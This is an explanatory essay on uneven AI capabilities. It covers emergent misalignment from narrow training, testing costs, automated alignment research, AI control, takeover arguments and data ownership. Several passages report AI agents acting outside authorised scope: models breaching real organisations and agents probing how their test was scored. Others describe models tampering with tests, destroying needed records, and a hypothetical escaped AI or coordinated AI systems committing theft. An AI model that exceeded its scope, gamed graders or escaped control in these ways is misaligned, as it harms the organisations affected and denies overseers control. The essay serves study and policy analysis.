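In *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, Giordani (2025) argues that training on insecure code wears away a model's earlier safety training and lets older behaviour return. He compared three versions of a Qwen coding model. The version trained on insecure code and the original pretrained version gave a harmful answer a similar, fairly high probability, while the version trained to be a helpful assistant gave it a much lower one. But OpenAI saw the same broad misalignment in a version of GPT-4o without safety training, where there was little to wear away, so erosion may explain part of the effect but probably not all of it.

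*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the effect by training a Qwen model on risky financial advice, but found it fragile. At first, 40 examples of good advice seemed to realign the model, and further training on bad advice no longer affected it. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid realignment largely disappeared and bad advice could misalign the model again. This casts some doubt on rapid realignment in other experiments, such as OpenAI's finding that 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated the misalignment.

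Another objection is that no developer trains a model on bad data alone. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites Minder and colleagues, who consider such training an unrealistic stand-in for the full process and recommend mixing in ordinary data. Dubiński and colleagues did this with GPT-4o and found that ordinary data could hide the misalignment. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of the standard questions. But when asked to format its answers as Python code, it gave misaligned answers 25.0% of the time, and the rate was still 22.3% when only a fifth of the data was insecure code.

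In another of their experiments, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with poisonous ingredients, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The model behaved well when a user mentioned being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. Training on ordinary conversations after the bad data reduced misalignment more than mixing the two did. After 10,000 such conversations, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to only 0.41% of questions, even in the code format.

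These experiments are small and use artificial data. They show convincingly that narrow training can change a model's behaviour in unrelated areas, but not how often this happens in commercial training.

### Misreading a situation and pursuing the wrong aim

KataGo always plays to win, so its defeats are failures of competence. A model that tampers with tests may understand what its user wants, and if so, its failure is one of aim. An agent that deletes customer records another department needs may have mistaken them for duplicates, or it may have learned that a smaller database earns a higher score. Explaining what the records are for would correct the mistake, but it might not stop an agent that had learned to shrink the database.

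In 2026, AI agents repeatedly acted outside the scope their operators had authorised. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured security tests. It is unclear from the public accounts whether the models mistook the organisations' networks for part of the exercise, which would be a gap in competence, or recognised them as real and attacked anyway, which would mean the models had the wrong aim.

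METR investigated a break-in by OpenAI's agents that July and concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how their test was scored. That looks more like a problem with their goals than with their competence. Training against graders could plausibly teach such behaviour, but the finding doesn't show what in their training caused it. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of a new model because it didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The model may have misunderstood its limits or disregarded them.

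Better instructions and more practice should reduce misreadings, but more practice against the same faulty grader could strengthen a wrong aim. Even a successful experiment may not show which of the two caused a failure, since a model can behave well in one context and badly in another, as Dubiński and colleagues found.

### The same gap in every firm

Even a rare failure can be serious if many organisations use the same model. Suppose 1,000 insurers each have a 1% chance of mishandling a new kind of claim. If their systems fail independently, about ten insurers will get it wrong. If they all use one model that handles the claim the same way for every insurer, there is a 99% chance that none fails and a 1% chance that all 1,000 do. The average is ten in both cases, but an industry can cope with ten failures much more easily than with 1,000 at once.

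Shared gaps also weaken automated review. If a model misses 5% of serious errors and an independent reviewer misses 5% of those, only 0.25% of the errors get through. If the reviewer is another copy of the model with the same gap, up to 5% get through. The copies of Claude that reviewed the Bun port did catch many errors, so a second look by the same model can be useful, though it's least useful for errors the model can't recognise.

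Using different models helps, but they may share some gaps. The adversary that Wang and colleagues trained only on KataGo also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Those rates are far below its 97% against KataGo, but a player that amateurs can beat shouldn't win any games against superhuman programs. People later adapted the method to beat several other programs. Language models from rival companies may also share gaps, because suppliers often sell the same environments, with the same faulty graders, to more than one customer.

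As with Waymo's cars, the developer of a shared model can correct a mistake everywhere at once, but every customer is exposed until then.

### Remedies and what they cost

Private tests, written by people who had no part in the training, are the most direct way to find gaps, but they can be very expensive. If a model makes no mistakes on 300 randomly chosen cases, we can be about 95% confident that it fails less than 1% of the time. Showing with the same confidence that it fails less than once in 10,000 cases takes about 30,000 cases without a mistake. If an expert charges $50 to check each case, testing one task costs $1.5 million. Testing the 20,000 occupational tasks in the earlier illustration would cost $30 billion, several times the cost of training on them. Most work doesn't need such a high standard, and automatic graders are cheaper, but a model may have learned to produce wrong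 answers that they accept.

The result also applies only to cases like those in the sample. Randomly sampled Go games between good players would rarely if ever have revealed the ring, and testers who didn't know about the recipes wouldn't think to ask about fishing trips. Testers can train an adversary to look for weaknesses, but this took a lot of computation even in a game with fixed rules.

A system could instead flag cases where its confidence is low and pass them to a person. This works well for difficulties it can detect. It would not have helped KataGo, whose estimated chance of winning was highest when it was about to lose. The adversary's estimates of who would win were less certain and changed more gradually, so comparing systems with different training might reveal some hidden gaps. The main drawback of flagging is false alarms. If a system flags 10% of 10,000 invoices, somebody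 has to read 1,000.

Developers can also look for warning signs inside the model. In OpenAI's experiments, the pattern linked to dubious characters became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, a level at which the standard tests found no misalignment. It was also more active in the model that had learned to cheat on coding problems. But the researchers knew what kind of misbehaviour they were looking for, and an unfamiliar kind could be much harder to find.

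The safest policy is to use a system only for tasks on which it has passed good tests. Firms then lose much of the benefit of a general assistant, because they have to keep people for everything else and pay for new tests whenever the work changes. It can also be hard to say what counts as a tested task. KataGo seemed to have passed every reasonable test of Go, but it still lost in some legal Go positions.

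Firms can limit what a system has permission to do as well as what it works on. An agent that can't delete records without approval will do less damage whether it misreads the situation or has the wrong aim. But each approval takes someone's time, and at the software company that He and colleagues studied, reviewers were already struggling to keep up.

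## What follows if checkable work is automated first

Human approval is useful only if people can tell good actions from bad ones. A manager can check whether an agent is about to delete the wrong records, but she may be unable to tell whether its five-year plan is wise. If developers train AI mainly on work with clear checks, that work could get much faster while people's judgement about what to do with the results hardly improves.

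### Getting what we can measure

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes this danger. Someone who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and see which ones work, but trial and error can't teach them to help Bob decide whether he *should* vote for her, because nothing that happens soon afterwards shows whether the advice was good. Machine learning widens the gap between how well we can do these two tasks, because it can test a huge number of strategies against anything we can measure quickly.

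Christiano expects people to use measures as stand-ins for what they care about, and the measures to become less accurate over time. Police could reduce complaints by suppressing them, and companies could raise profits by manipulating their customers. For a while people would notice and improve the measures. Eventually the system would become too complicated for people to correct by reasoning, and the corrections would themselves depend on trial and error against some other measure. People really would be getting richer for a time, so they might never all agree at any one moment that something had gone wrong.

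Institutions have long favoured what they can measure, and people have often managed to correct them. In the comments on Christiano's essay, Carl Shulman doubted that a slow decline would last. He argued that people with fairly trustworthy AI would use it to build more trustworthy AI and to undo harms such as those from websites that maximise clicks. If they could no longer do that, they would soon lose control altogether. Christiano agreed that the decline might be brief, perhaps about a year, and said his median expectation was that people would solve alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe.

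The argument would be much weaker if practice at checkable tasks also taught good judgement about everything else. Amodei expects roughly this from training on more and more tasks, and models already write well even though no program can reliably grade prose. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, reply that people can easily recognise good writing, so developers can train on human ratings. They are more worried about tasks where human ratings are systematically wrong. Developers also can't measure whether skill has carried over to a task they can't grade.

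### Capabilities research and safety research

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute apply the point to AI development. Capabilities researchers, who try to make AI better at tasks, can train a model, score it on a benchmark, change the training and repeat. Alignment researchers want to know whether a model would do serious harm if it had the chance, but they can't safely give it that chance, so they have to test stand-ins, such as honesty in artificial scenarios, and then judge what the results imply.

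The contrast between capabilities and alignment research isn't absolute. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. For "number go up" work, they check whether a score improved; for "normal science", they ask whether an experiment was sound and what it predicts; and for "conceptual research", they can only think and argue. Capabilities research includes a lot of "number go up" work, but it also needs normal science. Much alignment research is normal science too, including the insecure-code experiments, and it often needs less computing than capabilities research.

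Carlsmith is most worried about the conceptual part, such as working out which dangers to test for and whether a whole body of evidence shows that a system is safe. Much of policy and ethics is similar. People have argued about philosophy and politics for centuries and agree far less than they do about physics, so human ratings are a poor guide for training. Mistakes may also be harder to correct. A company can repeat a failed training run, but it may not get a second chance after releasing a dangerous model. In a reply to a reader of the essay, Carlsmith wrote that capabilities research may well be inherently easier to automate.

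Wei Dai, commenting on Christiano's essay, raised a problem that could remain even if AI did what its users wanted. Groups of people might settle space with their AIs' help and each build its own utopia, some of them terrible. He blamed this on insufficient "metaphilosophical paternalism", by which he seems to mean too little guidance in how to reason about such questions. AIs might also lock in a version of human values that people would reject if they understood their values better. Christiano considered these problems separate from making AI try to do what people want. They still matter here because tests can check whether an AI built the settlement its users asked for, but not whether they should have wanted it.

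### An experiment with automated alignment researchers

Some alignment work can be scored, and AI is already good at it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 ten known failures to fix, including deception, flattery of the user's opinions, and obedience to disguised harmful requests.

Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes. A separate program then scored the model on three to five benchmarks. The agents knew the benchmarks' names but never saw the test questions, and they weren't allowed to copy answers from a stronger model. They shared their results and tried again.

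For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A model that went from 40% to 70% would get 0.5. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which drops sharply if the share on any one benchmark is low. Shares of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of about 0.57 but a geometric mean of 0.4. Methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions didn't count.

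The agents made progress on all ten failures. In every case, their top method also improved performance on a benchmark they hadn't been told about. The selected methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and they reduced bad behaviour in almost all the longer test conversations.

For comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety proposed 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours of work on average. However, the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Picking the highest of many noisy scores overstates how good a method is. If 150 methods were equally good and chance moved each score by about three points, the top scorer would look about eight points better than it was. Chen and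 colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison.

They also had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released model. This suggests a weaker model can help align a stronger one. But Sonnet had been optimising for this kind of audit, and the early version had already had some alignment training.

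### Failures without a benchmark

Chen and colleagues chose failures that researchers already knew how to measure. The hidden benchmarks showed transfer to new tests of the same failure, which is valuable, but not to failures that nobody had identified. Even transfer to new tests required a variety of benchmarks during development, since methods developed against only one didn't generalise.

Suppose a model has the ten known failures and two unknown ones. Training that fixes the ten might also reduce the other two, leave them unchanged or make them worse, and the scores would be the same in each case. Chen and colleagues warn that fixing one failure can worsen another, which is why Sonnet had to work on all ten together. Sonnet couldn't have protected the model against a failure that wasn't on the list.

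Some failures may also be slow to appear. For example, an agent might start hiding its mistakes only after days of work. A GPU could run 144 half-hour experiments in the time it takes to run one that lasts three days. Chen and colleagues therefore expect that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, for which feedback is easier to get.

Someone also has to combine the results into a judgement about whether a model is safe. Bowkis and colleagues think that judgement could be wrong even if every study is correct. Suppose we start with even odds that a model is safe, and ten studies all come out well, each being twice as likely to do so if the model is safe than if it is unsafe. If the studies are independent, the chance that the model is unsafe falls to about 0.1%. If they all rest on the same assumption and amount to one study, it falls only to 33%. AI researchers that share weights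 and training may produce a lot of evidence with hidden dependencies like this.

Carlsmith is more hopeful, because automated experiments could improve the ways people check conceptual work. For example, researchers could keep recent string theory results out of an AI's training data, then test whether physicists from other fields can use the AI to reach them. A method of supervision that worked in this test might help with alignment arguments that people can't easily judge. Such a method would be harder to test on philosophy, where experts often disagree about the answers.

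The timing of safety work matters if AI remains uneven. In her 2025 talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology says one reason to expect lasting unevenness is that results can be hard to check. If AI improved evenly, she says, it might make sense to wait for better models before using them for safety research. If it doesn't, she says, people should develop safety and defensive uses now, so that these become some of the things AI does best.

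### The case that uneven systems are safer

The same gaps could protect people. An AI trying to take power would probably need to negotiate, manage organisations and deal with opponents who change their plans. If it learns mainly by practice, it may be bad at all of these. Reed expects an AI that improved itself in a data centre and then escaped to do about as badly as he does at the board game Twilight Imperium, where he loses his fleets early and the players he hoped to ally with invade him.

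Drexler argued that people could get the benefits of very advanced AI from services with bounded tasks, without building a single agent that pursues long-term goals of its own. Advocates of RL-as-a-service similarly think that models trained on well-defined tasks mostly do what their users want and pose little danger by themselves. They also think a market for such models would delay AGI, but they accept that people could misuse the models.

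Uneven systems also leave work for people, who can notice when something is wrong. Toner thinks teams of people and AI may remain important for a long time. She considers that a good sign for AI control, which uses monitoring and restrictions to keep AI systems safe even if they have bad aims.

If AI has to learn most jobs through use in the real economy, progress will be slower and easier to see. Reed thinks this would be "great news". A company that has to train its AI in thousands of restaurants can't do it in secret, and governments would have time to respond to early failures.

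### Why gaps may not protect people

Specialized AI systems could together do things that none could do alone. In a bank theft, for example, one system could find a weakness in the bank's software, another could write messages to its staff and a third could move the money. In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety, Christiano said that if people hand their work to 100 billion AI workers, they have created a collective system much more powerful than themselves. They may then be unable to reverse the decision, because the system could stop them.

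Companies also have reasons to remove people from the process. A firm that rejects every decision its managers don't understand will lose business to rivals that accept the profitable ones. In *On Jaggedness*, Coey expects firms to redesign jobs around what AI does reliably. Suppose a job has ten steps, and AI succeeds 99% of the time at each of the first nine but only half the time at the last. It completes the job about 46% of the time. If the firm eliminates the last step, that rises to about 91%, and the firm no longer needs the person who handled that step.

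The most serious problem is that an AI could be weak at most jobs and still be strong at the dangerous ones. Hacking suits targeted training because it happens on computers and often has a clear test of success. The agents that broke into real organisations in 2026 didn't need to be good at unrelated jobs. Forethought expects companies that want to automate AI research to also train on cybersecurity, mathematics and software, because skill at these carries over to research. The resulting AI would be good at both hacking and improving AI.

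Bounded services have this problem too, because AI research is a service that customers would pay for. Someone could use it to build the general agent that bounded services were meant to make unnecessary.

Gaps in an AI's abilities therefore provide some protection if it has to operate alone in unfamiliar situations. They provide much less if it has human accomplices, can call on other AI systems, or has a goal it can reach through a computer network. How long the protection lasts also depends on whether automated researchers find a better way for AI to learn.

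### Who controls the data

If AI needs real records of each kind of work, the organisations that hold them gain bargaining power. Reed thinks many of these organisations underestimate that power. He says Ukraine is already using its data as leverage, and that Europe could do the same with its long record of science and industry.

The bargaining power of firms that own records of skilled work depends on how much data AI needs. Suppose ten firms each have 100 years' worth of recorded work. If training an AI to do the work takes 1,000 years' worth, every firm can block the project and demand a high price. If it takes only one year's worth, any firm can supply enough, and competition between them will push the price down. Algorithms that learn from less data would therefore shift power from data owners to AI companies. The workers whose work was recorded may gain little in either case unless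 they have some control over the sale.

Reed suggests AI companies might also get around the owners by taking over industries one at a time, running the businesses themselves and learning from the results. Forethought suggests AI companies could buy data with their own shares. Sellers would then profit from the AI companies' growth, but much of the economy's knowledge could end up in a few companies.

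Toner adds that the order in which AI gains abilities affects who has power, and therefore how people develop AI afterwards. If AI can automate research before it can help officials assess that research, AI companies will gain an advantage over the governments that regulate them. New firms may also overtake older ones because they can build their work around AI from the start.

### What regulators could miss

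A single measure of general ability can hide the skills that matter most. Suppose one model scores 60 in each of ten fields, and another scores 100 in hacking and AI research but 50 in the other eight. Both average 60, but the second may be far more dangerous. In the Google DeepMind paper *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) propose measuring a model's whole profile of strengths and weaknesses instead.

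Regulators would also need to know what AI is doing inside AI companies, including how much of the research people still direct and check. In Forethought's scenario, AI could become much better at AI research while improving slowly at most other work. Someone who watched only employment figures and consumer products might then see little change until the intelligence explosion was well under way.

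Reed thinks this focus on laboratories may be misplaced, because the important progress will come from use in the wider economy. If he is right, regulators should pay more attention to who is buying records of people's work, which industries AI companies are entering and what their systems learn there. Rules that cover only laboratory research could miss a contract that lets an AI company record a hospital chain's nurses for a year and reserve the resulting model for that chain.
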